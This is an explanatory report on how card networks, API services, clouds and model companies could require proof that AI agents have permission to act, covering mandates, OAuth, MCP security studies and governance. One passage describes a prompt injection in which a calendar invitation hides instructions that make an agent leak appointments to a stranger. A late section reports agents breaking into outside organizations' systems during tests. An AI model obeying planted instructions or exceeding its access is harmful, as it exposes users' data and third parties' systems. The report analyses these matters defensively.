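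Mandates would supply evidence in such cases, but AP2 leaves dispute procedures to the networks. The networks still have to write a liability rule, though a signed record makes such a rule easier to apply. Mastercard told Sataua that customers would have the same protections for agent purchases as for other card purchases, and that Verifiable Intent could help to resolve disputes. When asked who would be responsible for a purchase outside the customer's instructions, Mastercard referred to Verifiable Intent again and did not name anyone.

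### Could networks refuse or reprice unproven purchases?

The networks have the contractual power to decline agent payments that come without proof, or to charge more for them, but first they have to detect that an agent is paying. If an agent such as Quill types an ordinary card number into a form, the issuer receives much the same message as it would if the customer had typed it.

The shop can see more, such as the visitor's network address and how quickly it fills in the form. Forestell notes that agents often match the patterns that fraud systems were built to block. Some unproven agents therefore already face a crude form of default distrust, though fraud systems reject them for looking suspicious rather than for lacking permission.

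A standard label would help identify payments by agents that use it. AP2 lets companies add a signal to a payment to show that an agent took part, and EMVCo says it may develop a common one. But an agent can leave the label out, so a payment without it could come from an agent or a person. Chip cards did not have this problem because the payment data showed whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal had read it.

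Networks could avoid the problem by applying a stricter rule to every online payment that uses an ordinary card number, whether a person or an agent types it. This would be too disruptive today, but that may change. By December 2025 more than half of the value of Visa's online payments used tokens instead of card numbers, and Visa's goal is 100%. If typed card numbers became rare, a network could decline them or raise the fee without affecting many people. Agents would then need their own tokens, which networks could issue only to registered agents. An unregistered agent could still pay by working in the customer's browser and using a token the shop has already saved for that customer.

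#### A reward instead of a penalty

Copying the 2015 rule would have less effect online, because merchants already pay for most online fraud. The networks could instead offer relief from this cost to merchants that check for proof. They already do this with 3-D Secure, a system in which the customer's bank confirms an online purchase, for example by asking the customer to approve it in the bank's app. If the bank confirms the purchase, it usually bears the cost of fraud.

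Suppose a shop receives 1,000 orders a month from unproven agents, each for $100. It makes $30 on each order, but refunds ten disputed orders after delivering the goods, which costs it $1,000. The shop still earns $29,000 a month from these orders, so it would lose money by refusing them all. But it would pay up to $1,000 a month for a check that moved the disputed charges to someone else. Under these assumptions, a liability rule gives the shop a reason to check agents but not to turn them away.

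Someone else has to bear the cost that the shop avoids. Issuers might do so if mandates reduced fraud enough. The networks could also require the agent company, by contract when it registers, to pay for purchases outside a mandate. That would place the cost on the company best able to prevent the mistake, but a large deposit or insurance requirement could keep small developers out.

#### Lost sales

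Merchants fear losing good customers as well as accepting bad payments. Many were reluctant to use 3-D Secure because the extra step made some shoppers give up. Lohe and Allen promote a Cloudflare setting that admits all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard, saying it lets merchants keep blocking other bots without losing sales. Amazon is an exception, with its own reasons to keep agents out, but few smaller shops could afford to do the same.

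The networks don't want to lose sales either, since they earn fees on payments. Phil Bruno of ACI Worldwide, which sells payment software, told Sataua that the card companies were in a "land grab for infrastructure standards". While they compete for agents, each has reason to make registration easy. If only one network declined unproven purchases, it could lose those sales to a rival.

#### Ways around the cards

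An agent company could also avoid cards. AP2 supports x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things over the web, usually with stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar). Google also plans for AP2 to cover instant bank transfers, such as India's UPI and Brazil's Pix. Payments outside the card networks could still require proof of permission, because the company that holds the customer's money could check a mandate before making the payment.

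Paying with stablecoins instead of cards would often mean giving up chargebacks. A stablecoin payment is normally final, so a customer who received the wrong shoes would depend on the shop's goodwill or a separate protection scheme. Some merchants would welcome final payments, but shoppers have little reason to. Stablecoins are better suited to an agent that pays a fraction of a cent for data, since few people would dispute such a small charge. Cards are likely to remain attractive for purchases like shoes, so the conditions that card networks set for agents will matter.

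### How many people would let an agent buy

Surveys disagree about how many people would let an agent complete a purchase, partly because they ask different questions:

- In ACI Worldwide's survey of fashion shoppers in the United States and Britain, 7% would let an AI assistant buy without their approval under conditions set in advance. More than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all.
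- PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let agents search and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorize payments.
- PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) cites a survey with the payment company Worldpay in which 45% were comfortable with agents completing purchases. In the same survey, 95% had at least one concern, and half of US consumers would trust such purchases more if fraud protections were clearly established.

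The 7% figure is the closest to the running-shoe example, because the customer never sees the final order. More people accept an agent completing a purchase, perhaps because that can also mean placing an order the customer has already approved. People were asked what they expect to do, and their answers may change once friends have bought something through an agent or a bank has refunded someone's mistake.

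If most shoppers keep the final decision, a simpler check will cover most purchases. The customer can approve the shoes, size and price in a banking app or at the shop's own checkout, so nobody has to interpret a list of limits. The networks could then require mandates only for purchases that nobody approves individually. Because so few people are ready to delegate those purchases, a strict rule would interrupt less trade now than after millions of customers had given agents their ordinary card numbers.

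## Clouds, API providers and permission for agent actions

Much of what people want from agents involves no payment. An agent may read a calendar, file a report or change a company's database, usually through an API, the interface a service offers to other programs. The service, the cloud provider that hosts the agent, or the company that supplies its AI model could require proof of permission before responding.

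### What each gatekeeper can see and refuse

Suppose an assistant called Tern manages people's appointments. Tern runs on a rented cloud server. It sends its user's instructions to a model company, whose model chooses the next step. Tern then calls the user's calendar service.

| Gatekeeper | What it normally sees | What it can refuse | What it usually can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar service | The account, the request and any proof of permission | That particular request | What the user asked Tern to do |
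| Cloud | Who pays for the server, and which addresses it contacts | A connection, or the whole server | What an encrypted request contains |
| Model company | The instructions, the text Tern reads and the action it proposes | The next step, or the customer | Whether the calendar service has granted permission |

Only the calendar service can compare a request with the permission the user has given. The cloud provider can see more if Tern runs on the provider's agent platform instead of an ordinary server. Some companies also fill several of these roles. Google, for example, runs a calendar, a cloud and the Gemini models.

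### OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

OAuth is the usual method for giving software limited access to an account. For example, people use it when they let a new app see their Google contacts. The app receives an access token, a string of characters that it sends with each request, instead of the user's password. Each token has a scope, which lists what its holder may do, and most tokens expire soon after they are issued.

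Many agents use OAuth through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to outside tools. Programs that offer these tools are called MCP servers. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and a year later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group. According to a July post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, developers download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month.

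The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorization optional. When an MCP server uses it, the agent's software requests access to the server's data or tools, and an authorization server asks the user for permission and issues the tokens.

### Reading a calendar without sending mail

Suppose Dana keeps her calendar and mail with an invented service called Postbox, and asks Tern to find a free hour for the dentist on Tuesday. The process works as follows:

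1. **First call.** Tern calls Postbox's calendar tool without a token. Postbox returns error 401, with directions to its authorization server and the name of the scope that Tern needs, "calendar:read".
2. **Introduction.** Tern gives the authorization server the web address of a file that describes Tern.
3. **Consent.** Tern opens the authorization server's page in Dana's browser. Dana logs in there and agrees to let Tern read her calendar.
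4. **Token.** The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and Tern exchanges it for an access token. Tern must also present a secret value that it created for this login, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
5. **Second call.** Tern repeats its request with the token. Postbox checks the token and returns Tuesday's appointments.

OAuth doesn't prescribe what a token looks like, but many services use a signed statement with contents like these:

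| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Postbox's authorization server |
| User | Dana |
| Software | Tern |
| Audience | Postbox's MCP server |
| Scope | calendar:read |
| Expiry | One hour after issue |

MCP servers must check each token's audience, meaning the service the token is for. Otherwise, if Tern obtained a token for a dishonest server, that server could use it to read Dana's calendar at Postbox.

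#### The refusal

Tern finds a free hour and tries to email the dentist. Its token doesn't cover mail, so Postbox refuses:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="mail:send"
```

Under the specification, an agent acting for a user should respond to this refusal by requesting the missing scope, so Dana will probably see a new screen asking whether Tern may send mail. If she declines, Tern can't send the message through Postbox. Agents should also give up after a few attempts, under the same specification.

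#### Revocation

If Dana later removes Tern in her Postbox settings, the authorization server stops issuing tokens to it. Tern loses access immediately if Postbox's MCP server checks the existing token with the authorization server on every request. If the MCP server checks only the token's signature and expiry time, Tern can keep reading for up to an hour. In either case, Tern may still have a copy of the appointments it has already read.

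#### A second agent

Suppose Tern asks Wren, another company's agent, to find a train that fits Dana's week. If Tern passed on its token, Wren could read the whole calendar, and Postbox's records would show the requests as Tern's. MCP's rules forbid Tern from sending the token to any MCP server other than Postbox's, so Tern may not pass it to Wren if Wren works as an MCP server.

The simplest solution is for Tern to tell Wren only which hours are free. If Wren has to read the calendar directly, Postbox could issue a second token that names both agents, covers only Tuesday and expires in ten minutes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes research systems whose tokens can lose permissions, but never gain any, when passed between agents.

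Tokens that are each well limited can still together allow too much. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that if two agents each have permission to make one purchase, they will make two in total. Somebody has to keep a shared count, as EMVCo proposes to do for card payments. Wei and Xiong also note that Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to communicate, has signed "agent cards" that show who an agent claims to be but don't limit the authority another agent passes to it.

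### What the clouds and NIST offer

Many agents don't use limited tokens. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, describes how people share their own passwords or long-lived API keys with agents because this is the fastest way to get started. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, often for everything the service offers. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived tokens with a narrow scope. It also recommends tying each token to a private key that the agent holds, so a thief can't use a copied token without that key.

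The large cloud providers sell services that give AI agents their own identities. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an agent an entry in a company's directory, where an administrator can restrict or disable the agent. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore gives agents identities and stores the tokens they need for outside services. Google Cloud provides agent identities on its own platform.

But cloud customers don't have to use these products. They can rent an ordinary server and run an agent there with a borrowed password. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all welcomed MCP's new version in the July post, but none of them promised to require authorization from the MCP servers it hosts. Smaller hosts are no stricter. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) lists Vercel, Railway, Fly.io, Render and Hugging Face Spaces as common places to run MCP servers, and finds that they give each server a public address without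 requiring any authentication.

NIST's work on agent identity and authorization is still at an early stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a proposal to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center still calls the project "potential" and asks for comments.

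NIST's guidance on tokens is further along. NIST (2026) announced the final version in September, with recommendations for federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, checking and revoking tokens. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a NIST blog post, followed in October.

The project focuses on agents that businesses use internally, not on unknown agents from outside, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. That makes the project more manageable, because a company can give its own agents identities and refuse agents without one. A public service doesn't have that control over its customers' agents. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is easy.

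### Whether MCP is repeating the web's mistake

Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP's developers should deal with security now, because adding it to a widely used protocol is slow and expensive. Their main example is HTTPS. Another is IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, which became a standard in 1998 but still serves only about half of internet users, partly because it doesn't work directly with the old system.

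They also describe two early signs of the problem in MCP. The first is in how agents identify themselves to authorization servers. In March 2025 MCP adopted dynamic client registration, which lets any agent register automatically. Many server developers lacked the expertise it required and often made mistakes. MCP has preferred the descriptive file that Tern uses since November 2025, and it formally deprecated dynamic client registration in July 2026. The old method still works, because removing it would cut off software that depends on it.

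The second sign concerns MCP servers that run on the user's own computer. In April 2026 OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits start these servers by passing a command from a settings file straight to the operating system. An attacker who can change the file can therefore run any program. One proposed fix, starting only verified servers, would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Anthropic replied that MCP's design relies on the settings being trustworthy, so application developers have to protect them.

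#### How many servers require authorization

Bucknall and colleagues don't claim to have shown that MCP already has a security deficit, and call for measurements. One had appeared in May. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the public internet and tested what each one required:

| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
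|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The first row includes open servers that aren't dangerous. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. A server that only provides bus times doesn't need a login, just as a public web page doesn't. However, one open server, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names and addresses.

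When Padilla tested 414 servers in July 2026, 91.8% had no OAuth, compared with about 70% in the earlier study. Some of the servers without OAuth may be protected by API keys. The two studies also used different methods to find servers, so the higher figure doesn't show that security got worse in two months.

OAuth didn't guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The old registration method caused problems on 96.6% of them. The sample probably overstates how common flaws are, because it included only servers that supported that method and left out 316 with strict company access controls. But a gatekeeper that checked only whether a server used OAuth would have passed all 119.

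These studies show that many servers go without protection when authorization is optional, but they don't show that the gap is getting harder to close, which matters more to the argument. One of Padilla's findings suggests that it may be easier to close than the web's was. Of 464 servers that were online in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. If developers replace servers this quickly, a safer default in the official software kits could spread quickly too. But the servers with the most users probably last longest, so they could keep old methods in use for years.

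#### Who decides what MCP requires

A small group could change those defaults. According to Bucknall and colleagues, two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have the final say over MCP, and only they can propose changes to how the project is governed. Under them, six core maintainers make the technical decisions. The foundation that houses MCP has eight top-level members, the most its charter allows: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter.

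At the IETF, by contrast, a committee of ten randomly selected participants chooses the leaders, and participants can start a process to remove a leader. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that large companies also have much influence at the IETF. They found no abuse of power at MCP, but they worry that its leaders could favor their employers' products or neglect security measures that those employers don't want.

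Unhappy developers could copy MCP's code and start a rival project. Bucknall and colleagues doubt this would work, because most of the companies that could support a rival already support MCP.

Concentrated control can also help security by letting maintainers act quickly. In July 2026 the maintainers released a version that was partly incompatible with earlier software and required agents to check that a login response came from the authorization server they had contacted. The IETF would probably have taken longer to make this change. But the maintainers still leave authorization optional.

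Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the official kits could warn users before an agent connects to an unverified server, as browsers warn about HTTP. This would protect Dana from a malicious tool, but to protect Postbox, the server would have to refuse agents that don't have permission.

### How a permitted action can do harm

Postbox can check whether Tern's token covers a request, but not whether the request is what Dana wanted. If Dana lets Tern send mail so that it can write to the dentist, the scope "mail:send" covers any message to anyone. Wei and Xiong describe how an instruction to send a particular summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail. The mail service then checks only that the credential is valid, so even though every part works as designed, nothing limits the message to Alice.

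More precise permissions would help. NIST mentions an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that would let Dana approve one message to one recipient. But Tern would then have to ask more often, and people who see many requests start approving them without reading. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim approves one. If Dana reads only one request in ten and approves the rest, she will approve about nine in ten of the harmful ones.

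Some model companies therefore let users approve a whole plan at once. This reduces the number of prompts, but an agent often discovers what it needs only after it has started. Zhou and Zhang also point out that a plan can require too much access from the start. For example, an agent could analyze records and write a report on its own computer, or it could send the records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan would still let the agent disclose records that the first plan would have kept private.

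Hostile text can cause a leak even when an agent has only modest permissions. Suppose someone sends Dana a calendar invitation with hidden instructions to copy her appointments to a certain web address. Tern is allowed to read the calendar and open web pages. Neither permission is excessive, but together they let Tern send her appointments to a stranger, and Postbox receives only an ordinary request to read the calendar.

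One defense is information-flow control, which attaches restrictions to data instead of tools. The system would label Dana's appointments as private and stop them from leaving by any route. The labels have to be accurate and stay with the information after the model summarizes it. A related defense separates facts from authority. In Wei and Xiong's example, a document contains the words "also copy Bob". The agent may take information from the document, but the document's author has no authority to add a recipient.

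A user can also withdraw permission before the agent acts. If Dana approves a message for Monday morning and changes her mind on Sunday, the message will still go out unless the system checks her permission again before sending it. Zhou and Zhang argue that systems need to check an agent's permissions throughout a task, including for work it has handed to other agents.

Researchers have built tools for most of these problems separately. Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems and found none that covered all five parts of their model: the original permission, the agent's plan, delegation, information flow, and changes over time. They propose granting permission for specific effects, such as sending this message to this person, instead of for tools. They prove that such limits hold under stated conditions, including that each tool's behavior is described accurately. They haven't measured how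 well the approach works in practice.

Permissions can limit how much damage an agent does, but within those limits the result still depends on the model. With permission to send only one message to the dentist, Tern could still cancel the wrong appointment. Wei and Xiong therefore go too far when they conclude that authorization, not model alignment (the effort to make models behave as people intend), should be the means of controlling agents.

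### Agents that broke into outside systems during tests

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta acknowledged that their agents had entered outside organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet.

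The outside organizations had not given these agents permission, so a flawless check on their side would have refused them. But an intruder gets around the check, for example by exploiting a software flaw or using a stolen password. Requiring every agent to present a token would not have fixed the flaw or shown that the password was stolen.

Whoever controlled the test network, whether the cloud or the tester, could more simply have limited the addresses an agent could reach. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends letting agents contact only addresses on a strict list where possible, and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. The paper uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. The list blocks every other address, so nobody has to judge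 whether an agent is hacking.

However, the list must be set up correctly, and Anthropic's cases began with a setup mistake. In voluntary guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit such mistakes.

The model company could also have intervened, because it can see the commands an agent proposes. But it was often running these tests itself, and a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking commands. To stop only the dangerous ones, it would have had to know which targets were real.

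### Who has reason to be strict

Services such as Postbox have the strongest reason to require permission, because they hold the data and their customers blame them for a leak. Large services already impose a similar rule on ordinary software. In October 2022, for example, Microsoft began requiring other programs to use OAuth instead of just a password to access its business email service. The rule doesn't stop an agent that works in the customer's own browser and uses the ordinary login, as Comet does.

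Clouds have weaker reasons to demand proof that agents have permission to act. They earn money from the computing that agents use, and a cloud that demanded this proof for every agent could lose customers to a competitor. It would also have trouble telling agents apart from the other programs on its servers. When a customer's agent attacks other companies, the cloud has to deal with the complaints and may have its network addresses blocked. Clouds are therefore more likely to suspend abusive customers than to check what each agent is allowed to do. Their agent identity services give them some reason to promote proof of permission, but also a reason to favor a system that makes it hard for customers to leave.

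Hosting companies could do more with little effort by requiring a login on every new MCP server unless the owner chose to make it public, much as web hosts turned on HTTPS for their customers. Someone publishing a bus timetable would have to change one setting to make it public. Such a host would have protected the company that accidentally exposed its customer records.

Model companies can refuse customers, but they can't stop anyone from downloading and running an open-weight model. A person who runs such a model on a home computer doesn't need a cloud either, so the service is the only one of the three gatekeepers left.

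American cloud providers already check customers against the Treasury Department's sanctions list, because they can face penalties for serving anyone on it, even unknowingly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers as well. These checks establish who is renting a server, but not whose accounts the agents on it may use. A customer with a genuine passport could pass them all and then run an agent that logs in with Dana's stolen password.
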